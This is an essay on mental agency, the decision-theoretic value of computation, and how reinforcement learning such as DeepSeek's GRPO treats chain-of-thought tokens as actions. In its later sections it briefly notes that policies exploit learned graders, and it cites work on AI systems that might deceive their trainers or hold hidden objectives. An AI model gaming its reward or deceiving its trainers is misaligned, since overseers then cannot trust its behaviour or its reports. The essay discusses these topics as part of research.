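Some philosophers would disagree with this description of the surgeon. They hold that people can lack knowledge because the stakes are high, so with a patient's life at risk, she does not know which kidney it is until she has looked again. If they are right, practical considerations affect how much evidence is enough for knowledge, as well as how an inquiry is run, but not which answer the evidence favours.

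Evidence can also bear on whether to check. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people who get evidence that they may have reasoned badly ought to double-check, and uses this to explain why they should not simply keep their belief. If the solver learned that they had been making arithmetic slips all evening, they would have a reason to multiply the factors back together, and perhaps also to be less sure of them. The two kinds of control therefore respond to some of the same facts, but whether to check is a separate question from whether the answer is right.

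### Reasoning as its own kind of activity

In his review of *Mental Actions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Matthew Boyle objects to treating the production of results as the model for all mental agency. He suggests that productive action is only one way of being active. He discusses Thomas Crowther's example of someone listening to a songbird. The listener is staying in a position to hear whatever the bird sings, rather than trying to bring about a moment of hearing that would complete the task.

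In "'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason" (2011), Boyle extended the point to belief. He argued that someone who believes something for a reason is active for as long as they hold the belief for that reason, not only when they deliberate and reach a judgement. On this view, reasoning is not a managed process that happens to produce a belief at the end.

Boyle's point does little to challenge Hieronymi, who also resists treating belief as a mere state in contrast to an activity. It counts against the view that the solver manages everything up to the final answer and only then evaluates. In going from 16 to 4² and then to the factors, the solver settles a series of small questions about numbers. Each intermediate result is a conclusion, and no prize could make the solver believe that 16 is 5². But the solver could still have been paid to carry on with trial division. Boyle's point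 shows that evaluation is a larger part of reasoning than it first seemed, but it doesn't change the status of decisions about method, checking and stopping.

### Whether accepting a result is one more chosen step

The opposite objection is that accepting a result is also something people choose for its effects. Steup (2017), in *Believing intentionally*, argues that people can believe intentionally. In his examples, a person has reasons for and against a claim, deliberates about what attitude to take, and then takes that attitude because they have decided to. Thomas Pink makes the related claim that decisions to act are themselves goal-directed actions. Kearl, in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, models control over belief on control over action, without claiming that people can believe at will.

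Cases of mixed evidence make the objection attractive. A doctor might have a patient with some symptoms of an infection and others that suggest something else. She has to settle on a diagnosis eventually, and when she does depends partly on how dangerous it would be to wait. She may therefore seem to accept the diagnosis because accepting it now is better than staying in doubt.

Hieronymi can ask which reasons moved the doctor. If the symptoms convinced her that it was an infection, she formed a belief in the usual way. If the danger of waiting moved her, she may have started treatment without believing the diagnosis. Hieronymi says something similar about trust in the interview with Marshall. A parent may leave a job to a child for the sake of the child's development, while doubting that the child will finish it. The parent acts as if they trusted the child, but does not fully trust the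 child.

"Accepting a result" can therefore mean two things. A solver with one minute left in an exam may write down a guess for 89 × 97 because a wrong answer loses no marks. This is an ordinary action, chosen for its effects, and the objection is right about it. Hieronymi's argument applies only to the other kind of acceptance, being convinced that the product is 8,633. So the distinction holds only if believing an answer involves more than treating it as settled. If a thinker only ever wrote answers down and relied on them, evaluative control would have nothing left to explain.

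### Where the difference in kind falls

If Hieronymi is right, choosing a method, checking and stopping are ordinary actions with an unusual object, the person's own inquiry. The solver could have asked a friend to multiply 89 by 97 for the same reasons and with the same purpose. Choosing to multiply them mentally instead is the same kind of decision.

Only concluding is different, and it is part of practical as well as abstract thinking. Someone who intentionally presses a switch settles whether to press it, either beforehand or in pressing it, and forms that intention by evaluative control. Acting on the world thus depends on the same special kind of control as a proof does. The distinction is between settling a question and doing something about it, and lighting a room and factoring a number each involve both. A being that drew correct conclusions from whatever evidence reached it, but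 never chose what to look into, would have only evaluative control. Given 8,633, it might see at once that the number was odd, but it could not decide to try squares.

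## The value of a computation: when to think, check and stop

Multiplying 89 by 97 to check a factorization takes time, and the solver may already be right. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is, how much it would matter and how long the multiplication takes. These factors can be weighed using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, which treats each computation as an action and values it by its expected benefit.

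*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson noted that decision-makers could value a computation like any other source of information, by how much they expected it to improve the decision. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way, and later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that deliberate by the best possible policy before they act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, which they set out in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991) and applied to the board game Othello. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarizes cognitive science research, they held that a computation's value depends on the time it takes and on whether it leads the agent to choose a different external action from the one it favoured before.

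### Whether a check is worth its cost

Suppose the solver has narrowed the factors of 8,633 to two candidate pairs, 89 × 97 and 79 × 107, and knows that exactly one is right. The solver favours 89 × 97 and gives it a probability p of being right. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns nothing. Multiplying 89 by 97 would settle the question, but the time it takes would reduce the score by 0.05 points.

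Without the check, the solver answers 89 × 97 and can expect to earn p. With the check, the solver is certain to answer correctly and earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The value of the check is the difference:

(1 − p) − 0.05

The first term is the probability that the favourite is wrong, in which case the check makes the solver switch and gain a point. The check is worth 0.35 when p is 0.6, so the solver should make it, but −0.02 when p is 0.97, so the solver should answer straight away. Its value is zero when p is 0.95.

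The general formula for the value of a computation c, assuming that the thinker chooses immediately afterwards, is:

VOC(c) = E[max μ′] − max μ − cost(c)

Here max μ is the expected payoff of the option that looks best now, and max μ′ is the expected payoff of the option that will look best once the result of c is known. E means the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, max μ is p and E[max μ′] is 1.

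By this formula, a computation that cannot change the choice has no benefit. Liu (1999), summarizing a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists this as one of two reasons not to compute. The other is that the time it takes outweighs the gain. Riley, the student in Woodard's example, checks that x = 15 and becomes more confident. The check benefits Riley only to the extent that it might have exposed a mistake, and the extra confidence does not itself count as a benefit.

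A solver who follows the formula meets the test of sensitivity to consequences. If a correct answer earned 10 points, the check would be worth 10 × 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.25 even at p = 0.97, so the solver would check. If wrong answers earned as much as correct ones, the check would be worth −0.05 whatever p was, so the solver would skip it.

Giving 89 × 97 = 8,633 a probability of 0.6 may seem odd, since the equation follows from rules of arithmetic that the solver knows. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) deals with this by allowing people to treat logically impossible states of the world as possible. Computing rules out some of these states by showing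 that they are inconsistent. Before multiplying, the solver treats a world in which 89 × 97 is some other number as possible.

### Several computations in a row

The formula above can lead a solver to stop too early when two checks help only together. Suppose p is 0.6 and the solver has to multiply 89 by 97 in two parts, 89 × 90 = 8,010 and 89 × 7 = 623, with 0.05 deducted for each. Suppose also that neither result makes the solver any surer of the answer until they add the two. Each part on its own is then worth 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, so a solver who looks only one step ahead stops. But the two parts together settle the question and are worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

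Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best policy also continues. The rule therefore never runs too long, but it tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one computation to change a person's mind.

The remedy is to treat thinking as a sequence of decisions. In the version that Hay and colleagues give, the state is the list of results so far, which determines what the thinker should believe. In each state, the thinker either performs another computation at a cost of c or stops and takes the option that looks best. The value of a policy is:

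E[max μ at stopping − c × N]

where N is the number of computations performed. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation to match. It is the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The thinker stops when no computation has a positive value. By this definition, working out 89 × 90 is worth 0.3, because it makes 89 × 7 worth working out.

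Hay and colleagues show that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the penalty for one computation. At p = 0.6, knowing the answer would add 0.4 points and each check deducts 0.05, so the solver should make at most eight checks on average, even if the checks are unreliable.

In a particular case, though, there may be no limit to the points a solver spends on checking. If one unreliable check supports the favourite and the next counts equally against it, the solver is back where they started and cannot recover the points already spent. If the first check was worth making, so is the third. Hay and colleagues construct an example of this kind to show that a perfectly rational thinker can spend more on a decision than it was worth.

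The same mathematics covers what to think about. Another of their examples has three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. It costs 0.2 to find out exactly what either of the uncertain options is worth. The best place to start depends on the value of the third option:

| Value of the third option | Choose at once | Investigate the first option first | Investigate the second option first |
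|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The first two options are the same in each row, but bad news about the second is more useful when there is something decent to fall back on. Because the value of pursuing a line of thought depends on what the alternatives are, a thinker can't rank lines of thought by fixed priorities and work down the list.

### If every thought needed a prior thought

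Working out the value of a computation also takes thought and time. If the solver has to calculate whether to check, it seems they should first calculate whether that calculation is worth making, and so on without end.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used a regress like this against the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider how to act. On that view, a chef has to recite the recipe silently before cooking, and a chess player has to run through the relevant maxims before moving. But considering can also be done well or badly. A hero about to rescue a drowning man needs enough sense to think of a relevant principle rather than a cooking recipe. If that sense always came from earlier consideration, the hero would first have to consider what to consider, and could never begin. Ryle applied the argument to reasoning too, saying that people who had to plan every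 thought before having it would never think at all, because planning is also thinking and would have to be planned first.

A related problem arises in economics. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, uses the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, D0, the person chooses an amount. In a larger problem, D1, they can also choose a method for working out the amount. In D2, they can also choose a way of selecting that method, and each further level can be enlarged in the same way. Lipman explains why theorists can't just stop at D1. If people choose imperfect actions because finding the best one is too hard, it is strange to assume that they can find the best method of choosing.

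Ryle's regress is that a person who must choose every thought by means of an earlier one can never start thinking. The economists' regress concerns justification, because a person can start with any method that occurs to them but may have no good reason to use it over another. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that people do stop moving to higher levels in daily life, and that the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

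### Skill, training and simple rules

Ryle answered that intelligence lies in how people do something and does not require a separate act beforehand. When a clown trips on purpose, the skill is in the tripping itself, not in a private plan that causes it. Skilful people are also ready to notice and correct their mistakes. For example, a practised solver may see that a product looks too large and multiply again without first considering whether to check.

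Training can produce this kind of control in a machine. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, note that finding the best strategy for choosing computations takes so much computation that one founder of the theory gave up on it. They instead trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. In one task, the network had to pick the best of two or three items. At each step it could choose an item or give up some reward for another noisy estimate of one item's value. Chen and colleagues then froze the network's weights and found that it sampled items more when their value was uncertain and soon sampled the worst of three less, as the optimal model does. Training had already shaped these choices, so the network did not have to deliberate about whether each estimate was worth getting.

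Russell and Wefald had a similar solution in mind. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of another chapter of their work, they stressed compilation, which turns knowledge that an agent would have to reason from into rules it can apply directly.

People can follow some simple rules without calculating value. A person looking for a conference hotel might want a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. They look at rooms one at a time, stop searching when they find one that meets all four conditions, and book it. This method is known as satisficing. But Thorstad notes that it can lead them to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one at the top of their price range.

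Rules about when to check have the same weakness. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Careful calculation would catch this error, but doing it every time would waste effort on the many quick answers that are right. Thorstad concludes that even someone who controls their thinking rationally will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

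### Choosing the best option at every level

Lipman instead keeps the assumption that people choose the best option they can see. In his example, someone can have either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They can choose immediately, try to test the number, look for a better test, or buy a book that might contain one. Lipman adds each of these possibilities to the model, together with the person's uncertainty about it. He proves that repeating this step eventually reaches a fixed point, where the options already include every way of reducing the uncertainty, although this may take infinitely many levels and further levels after those. The person then chooses the option that looks best.

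The economist building the model, rather than the person it describes, goes through these levels. Thorstad objects that the enlarged problems look less and less like the ones that people with limited time face. The person also still needs an impression of which option is best, and the proof doesn't explain that impression because Lipman takes it as given.

All of these replies require abandoning the claim that thinkers deliberately choose every step of their thinking. The solver can weigh the time a check takes against the risk of a mistake. But the decision to weigh them, or the sense that 97% is close enough, has to come from skill, training or an unexamined impression. Hieronymi similarly concluded from her own regress argument that control over one's decisions cannot always consist of further decisions.

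The solver may still have control. Someone may check more carefully when the stakes are high without ever deliberating about it, and the checking would still be sensitive to its consequences. But learned control can also outlast its purpose, as the drilled pupil's checking did. So such control can be goal-directed without earlier deliberation, but whether it is depends on how far it adapts when the effort involved or the benefits change.

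### How well people choose what to compute

Planning normally leaves no visible trace, but psychologists can make parts of it visible by hiding information that people need. In one experiment, 95 participants guided a cartoon spider along three steps of a web to collect points. Each location was equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a location to reveal its value, but had to wait three seconds after each click. They could stop clicking and move the spider at any time. With this set-up, the experimenters could calculate the best clicking policy.

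People came fairly close to the best policy. They earned 0.92 points less per round than it would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. About 81.5% of their clicks explored a route that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the best policy, depending on the penalty assumed for each click. People were also more likely to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, though they responded less to the size of the lead than they should have.

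A follow-up experiment let participants click to reveal locations in any order. When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, participants usually looked there first, which was the best policy. When the values were similar everywhere, they preferred to work forwards from the start, although looking first at the second step would have been just as good. This preference did little harm to their performance. The main weakness of the evidence is that clicking is a bodily action that brings in new information. People may be better at choosing clicks than at choosing thoughts, especially when they have to keep the results in memory.

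Chess lets researchers study thinking that happens in the head. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used a chess program to find the move that looked best after a very shallow search and the move that was best after a deep one. They measured how much thinking would help by the difference in the probability of winning between the two moves.

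Players thought for longer when thinking would help more. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time spent on a move increased by about 0.67 seconds in games where each player had one minute, and by about 6.7 seconds in games where each had ten. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players.

Players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their move, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player should expect, given uncertainty about each move. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It predicted thinking time even in positions where the shallow and deep searches agreed on the best move, which suggests that players respond to how unclear a position is.

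These results do not show that players weigh the benefits and drawbacks of thinking longer, and Russek and colleagues do not assume that they do. A player might keep thinking until one move feels clearly better than the rest. That would take longer in unclear positions and produce much the same pattern. Such a rule would also avoid the regress.

### How computations differ from other actions

*Learning to select computations* assumes that computations have no external effects and therefore always have a negative immediate reward. Their only benefit is to improve a later choice. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) similarly assumes that "thought actions" earn no reward and leave the external state unchanged.

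It is safe to explore bad options in thought. Hay and colleagues compare computations with trials in a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them and loses money on bad ones. A chess player who imagines giving away the queen still has the queen, and has spent no more time than it takes to imagine a good move. Algorithms designed for bandit problems therefore tend to explore too little when used to guide thinking, neglecting unpromising options that are worth thinking about. They also have no rule for when to stop, because a gambler collects rewards while learning, whereas a thinker collects none until they stop and choose.

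Thinking still takes place in the world. Sezener (2018) notes in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that internal and external actions may draw on the same resources, such as time and energy. A chess player's clock runs down during thought, and a driver who deliberates too long at a junction may miss the gap in the traffic. Theorists usually represent such effects as a fixed penalty per computation. That works well for a factoring problem, which stays the same however long the solver takes, but less well for the driver, whose options change during deliberation. Because computations use time and energy, a thinker also has some reason to want ones that use less.

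Apart from these differences, the theory values computations and other actions in the same way. Its formula came from work on the value of information, and statisticians use the same reasoning to decide how many items from a batch of products to test. The solver could calculate the value of asking a friend to do the multiplication in the same way as the value of doing it mentally, which supports treating the decision to check as an ordinary action. The theory also doesn't specify the final payoff. A chess player's payoff comes from a move against an opponent, but the solver's can come entirely from giving the right answer.

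## Chain-of-thought tokens as actions in reinforcement learning

Decision theorists treat a step of thought as an action to calculate whether the step is worthwhile. Companies that train reasoning models do the same to change how the models think. During reinforcement learning, every token of the chain of thought is an action, and the training algorithm makes it more or less probable depending on how well the whole response turned out.

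### From prompt to verdict

For a model given the prompt "Factor 8,633", the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Once the response ends, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and awards 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that in most reinforcement learning an action can have several possible results. The mouse on the icy floor, for example, can set off to the right and slip to the left. In text generation, the next state is always the old text with the new token added at the end, so the only randomness is in which token the model samples. A reasoning token's only immediate effect is therefore to change the text the model reads before it writes the next token.

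In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so a token becomes more probable when it matches what somebody wrote at that point. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and makes a token more probable because of what happened after the model wrote it.

### How one verdict changes every token

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

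log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₁ is its first token, and π is the policy. The simplest training rule, an old method called REINFORCE, changes the model's adjustable numbers θ as follows:

new θ = θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt, and α sets the size of the step. The last term, the gradient, is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of the response fastest. The rule raises that probability when R is above b and lowers it when R is below b. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the gradient is too, and the same R − b multiplies each token's term.

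DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 responses to "Factor 8,633" and 4 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.732, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.577. Suppose also that 4 of the 16 multiply the factors back together, and 3 of those are right.

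| | Right | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that check | 3 | 1 | 3 × 1.732 − 1 × 0.577 = 4.6 |
| Responses that do not check | 1 | 11 | 1 × 1.732 − 11 × 0.577 = −4.6 |

The tokens that begin a check become more likely, and the tokens that would have ended the response there become less likely. This happens because right answers followed checks more often, even though nobody scored the checks or defined them for the algorithm. If a remark appeared in 2 of the 4 right responses and 6 of the 12 wrong ones, its advantages would sum to zero, so on balance the algorithm would not change its probability. If all 16 responses were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

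### Credit for individual steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the final reward leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible for the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A correct response may include failed divisions that contributed nothing, and an incorrect one may contain excellent reasoning up to a slip in the last line.

*OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change, from before the token to after it, in the model's chance of eventually getting the answer right if it continues under its current policy. The invented figures below apply this definition to groups of tokens in a right response and compare the results with R − b, which is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for every token.

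| What the model writes | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Ideal credit | R − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several failed divisions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "Try squares instead" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 93² − 8,633 = 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 89 × 97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The ideal credits add up to 0.75, so they divide the surprise in the result among the steps that produced it. The simple rule gives the full 0.75 to each token, including those in the failed divisions. Failed divisions also turn up in wrong answers, so the errors tend to cancel, but only over many responses.

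An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to estimate the chance of success from a partial response. DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using this second model. It is usually about as large as the first, so training requires much more computation. Success is also especially hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because a model that reflects may later contradict what it wrote earlier. An early mistake matters much less if the model is likely to correct it later. The more control a model has over its own reasoning, the harder it is to predict from a partial response how the reasoning will end.

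### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. It used a prompt template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A rule-based program rewarded accuracy and format with equal weight. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run that produced R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

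DeepSeek did not use a trained model to grade the reasoning, because the policy tends to exploit such graders in large-scale training. It also did not start with worked solutions written by people, because these often omit the reflection and verification that go into finding an answer. After 8,200 steps, the company raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and response length both jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting useful reasoning short.

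At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reflecting. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the model stops partway through some algebra, writes "wait" several times, and returns to the original equation. The word adds nothing to the algebra, so if training favoured it, this was probably because the text after "wait" tends to re-examine what came before, and re-examining led to more right answers.

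These habits came partly from R1-Zero's pretraining data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this exposure let V3-Base produce plausible attempts, so that reinforcement learning could select the good ones. If none of the model's 16 responses contained a check, the algorithm would have no check to reward.

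DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. Because R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model further on selected responses and other material such as writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The early examples used the first person because users find such reasoning more engaging, so R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering. When R1 writes "I should check this", reinforcement learning may have produced the checking, but the word "I" comes from DeepSeek's decision about how the examples should be written.

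### Training since DeepSeek-R1

Much of the later work extends the same method to longer tasks in which a model uses tools. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a shift from reasoning to agentic reinforcement learning. In reasoning reinforcement learning, a model writes a single response, which for R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In agentic reinforcement learning, a model takes turns with an environment such as a web browser or a codebase. The action is often a whole turn, and the model sees only part of the state. Agents in one software-repair setup averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

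A single final reward is even less informative at this scale. If an agent makes a bad tool call in its third turn and then does everything well, the simple rule of treating every turn equally penalizes the later turns as heavily as the bad one. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that assign credit more precisely. Of these, 31 are for agentic or mixed tasks and 21 are for reasoning alone. Some score each step of the reasoning, and others restart the model from the middle of a response to see how often it succeeds. But according to Yang and colleagues, the dominant methods still don't use a second model to estimate the chance of success, and nearly all wait for the full result before assigning credit.

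*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) observes that existing agentic methods do not distinguish reasoning tokens from action tokens within a turn. A sentence about which file to delete and the command that deletes it both become more or less probable depending on how the task turned out, so the algorithm treats deciding what to think and deciding what to do as the same kind of event.

### When training produces thinking

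A thought earns no reward and doesn't change the world, so it is not obvious why this kind of training should lead a system to think. Hanna and Corrado studied the question with a model they call a thought MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It includes states, actions, rewards and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it.

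A thought MDP adds thought states and thought actions to a standard Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent chooses either an environment action or a thought action, and its policy can depend on both the environment state s and the thought state τ. Environment actions work as they do in a standard MDP. A thought action moves the agent from τ to another thought state τ′, leaves s unchanged, and gives zero reward. Thought states don't affect the environment's transitions or rewards. For a model factoring 8,633, s is the question, τ is the text of the reasoning so far, and giving the final answer is the environment action.

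Let V(s, τ) be the expected discounted reward under the agent's current policy. A thought action that leads to τ′ is worth γ × V(s, τ′), because the agent receives no reward on that step and continues from τ′ on the next.

Their Proposition 4 is that an optimal policy, which already chooses the right action in every situation, never thinks. An agent that thinks for n steps before acting could have taken the same environment actions immediately and received the same rewards, without the delay discounting them by γⁿ.

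Thinking can therefore help only an agent whose policy is still imperfect. By Theorem 5, if improving the policy makes the agent switch from acting to a thought action, that thought action must lead to a thought state with a higher value under the current policy. This means the agent must already behave better after the thought than before it.

For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Acting at once has an expected return of 0.2, but the agent can first move to a thought state with an expected return of 0.9. Moving there is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the improved policy thinks first. The agent should then act, because another thought would have to lead to a state worth more than 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, which is impossible if the maximum return is 1. In general, the agent stops thinking when no available thought has a higher discounted value than acting. Training may later also improve what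 the agent does without thinking. Once acting at once is worth 0.9, the agent no longer thinks first, because thinking first is worth only 0.81.

A thought state must be worth more than acting immediately for the agent to choose it, but a higher value is not sufficient, because thinking delays the reward. If acting is worth 0.2, a thought state worth 0.21 is not enough, since the delay reduces its value to 0.189. Now suppose the useful thought state is two steps away, and the agent currently acts for 0.2 when it reaches the state in between. The first step is then worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the agent does not take it. But the agent can learn this chain of thoughts backwards from the end. If it sometimes reaches the middle state by chance and learns to continue from there, that state becomes worth 0.81, and the first step becomes worth 0.729.

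All of this depends on the policy the agent starts with. If the agent behaves the same way in every thought state, all thought states have the same value, and no thought can improve on acting. For thinking to help, the agent's thoughts must already be linked to competent behaviour. Pretraining creates this link in language models, because in human text a correct intermediate result usually comes before a correct answer.

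Hanna and Corrado assume that rewards are never negative, because if all rewards were negative, an agent could gain by thinking merely to delay them. Suppose the only available action gives a reward of −1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ten steps of thought shrink the loss to 0.35 even if the agent learns nothing from them, so it would do best to think forever. In this model, a thought's value depends on its effect on discounted reward, and a thought can have such an effect without helping the agent find a better answer.

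The theory fits language models imperfectly. Yang and colleagues note that training usually sets their discount factor to 1, so a right answer receives the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 30. Under Proposition 4, thinking then neither raises nor lowers an optimal policy's return. This may help explain why R1 still overthinks some simple questions, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports. PPO as usually applied does add a small penalty at every token for departing from an earlier version of the model, which DeepSeek suspected would keep responses short. Language models may also always need to think about some problems. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may never be able to produce the answer to a long calculation immediately, however much it is trained.

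### Two tests of the theory

According to Theorem 5, reinforcement learning can lead a language model to think only if the model already does better after thinking. Hanna and Corrado tested this by giving existing models sums of four-digit numbers and forcing them either to state the total at once or to go through partial sums first. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, was right about 5% of the time without the partial sums and about 96% of the time with them.

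With 1 point for a right answer, the thought state that contains the partial sums therefore has a value of about 0.96, compared with about 0.05 for answering at once. Even with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per token, writing the partial sums would be better than answering at once if they took up to about 290 tokens. Because the experimenters forced the partial sums, the test shows only that writing them would raise the expected reward. Whether the model learns to do so in training depends on whether it ever writes them unprompted.

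The second test used no language. It took place in a gridworld, a small map of squares that an agent crosses one square at a time. Pretraining taught the agent to head for different goals according to a label it received. In a new task, the agent could also emit labels to itself. Emitting a label did not change the grid, but the agent, following its pretrained policy, then headed for the matching goal. Reinforcement learning taught the agent to use these labels. These thought actions fell from about 30% of its actions at first to about 15% later, as one would expect if the agent was learning to do without some of the thoughts.

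This is a very simple form of cognitive agency, in which the agent gives itself an instruction and then follows it. The experimenters had to supply the labels and the habit of obeying them. Through reinforcement learning, the agent learned only when to use each label. R1-Zero looks similar. It learned both "wait" and the kind of text that follows it in pretraining, and reinforcement learning changed how often it used them.

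### Whether "action" is only a label

The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't require an action to be more than an output. One could describe a coin as a policy with two actions, heads and tails. A model that has only been pretrained also has states and next tokens, though it has never received a reward. *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*, an online essay, warns that calling trained networks agents assumes what needs to be shown, and recommends the neutral word "policy". The same caution applies to calling tokens actions.

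Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a related objection. He argues that language models draw their tokens at random, and that this randomness does not amount to choice or authorship. He is right that randomness is not choice, but the case for counting tokens as goal-directed actions does not depend on randomness. A model that always took its most probable token could still write the check that training had reinforced. Keshet also argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that owns its outputs as commitments. That is a much stronger requirement than goal-directed action, and the mouse looking for cheese would not meet it either.

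A reasoning model differs from the coin in how its probabilities came about. In the group of 16 responses, checking became more probable because right answers tended to follow it. If the grader had rewarded only short responses, the same algorithm would have made checking less probable. This dependence on consequences is a fact about the training, whether tokens are called "actions" or "outputs".

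### Which tokens count as thoughts

In a thought MDP, a thought action is one that earns no reward itself, so which tokens count as thought actions depends on the grader. If the grader is a program that scores only the text between the answer tags, the tokens before those tags are thought actions. The same tokens would become environment actions if the program also scored the reasoning.

When DeepSeek developed R1 from R1-Zero's method, it tried to stop the model from mixing languages by rewarding the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This rewarded the reasoning tokens directly, and the model's performance fell slightly. In the final round of training, the helpfulness score depended only on the summary that users read, while the harmlessness score depended on the whole response, including the reasoning. A sentence of reasoning could therefore count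 as a thought for the helpfulness score and as an environment action for the harmlessness score.

The grader determines whether reasoning tokens are only an aid to thinking or part of the work being scored. This weakens the claim that actions in thought form a natural kind distinct from other actions, but it doesn't show that reasoning tokens are not actions. An examiner likewise decides whether a student's rough work counts towards her mark, and the student writes it on purpose either way.

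### Past reward and present goals

A more serious objection is that the training history explains how a habit arose, but a habit need not serve any goal now. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, accepts that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but notes that this leaves open which internal objectives it creates, if any. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) similarly distinguishes a system's behavioural objective, which its behaviour happens to serve perfectly, from an objective that the system contains and uses to select what to do. Any system has a behavioural objective, arguably even a bottle cap, but far fewer have an objective of the second kind.

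R1-Zero may check its work because it represents getting the right answer as a goal and checks as a means to that goal. Or it may have many reflexes, such as following a factorization with a multiplication. Both get the same reward, so the algorithm strengthens whichever the model has. Evolution has likewise produced some organisms that only carry out inherited routines and others, such as humans, that also work out how to get what they want.

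### Butlin's argument for minimal agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) defends the usual vocabulary of reinforcement learning in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action when learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, a bird learns to eat red pellets because something in its visual system responds to them and the pellets taste good. But AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also meets this condition, even though it doesn't seem to be an agent. It learns to output "panda" because certain patterns inside it go with pictures of pandas.

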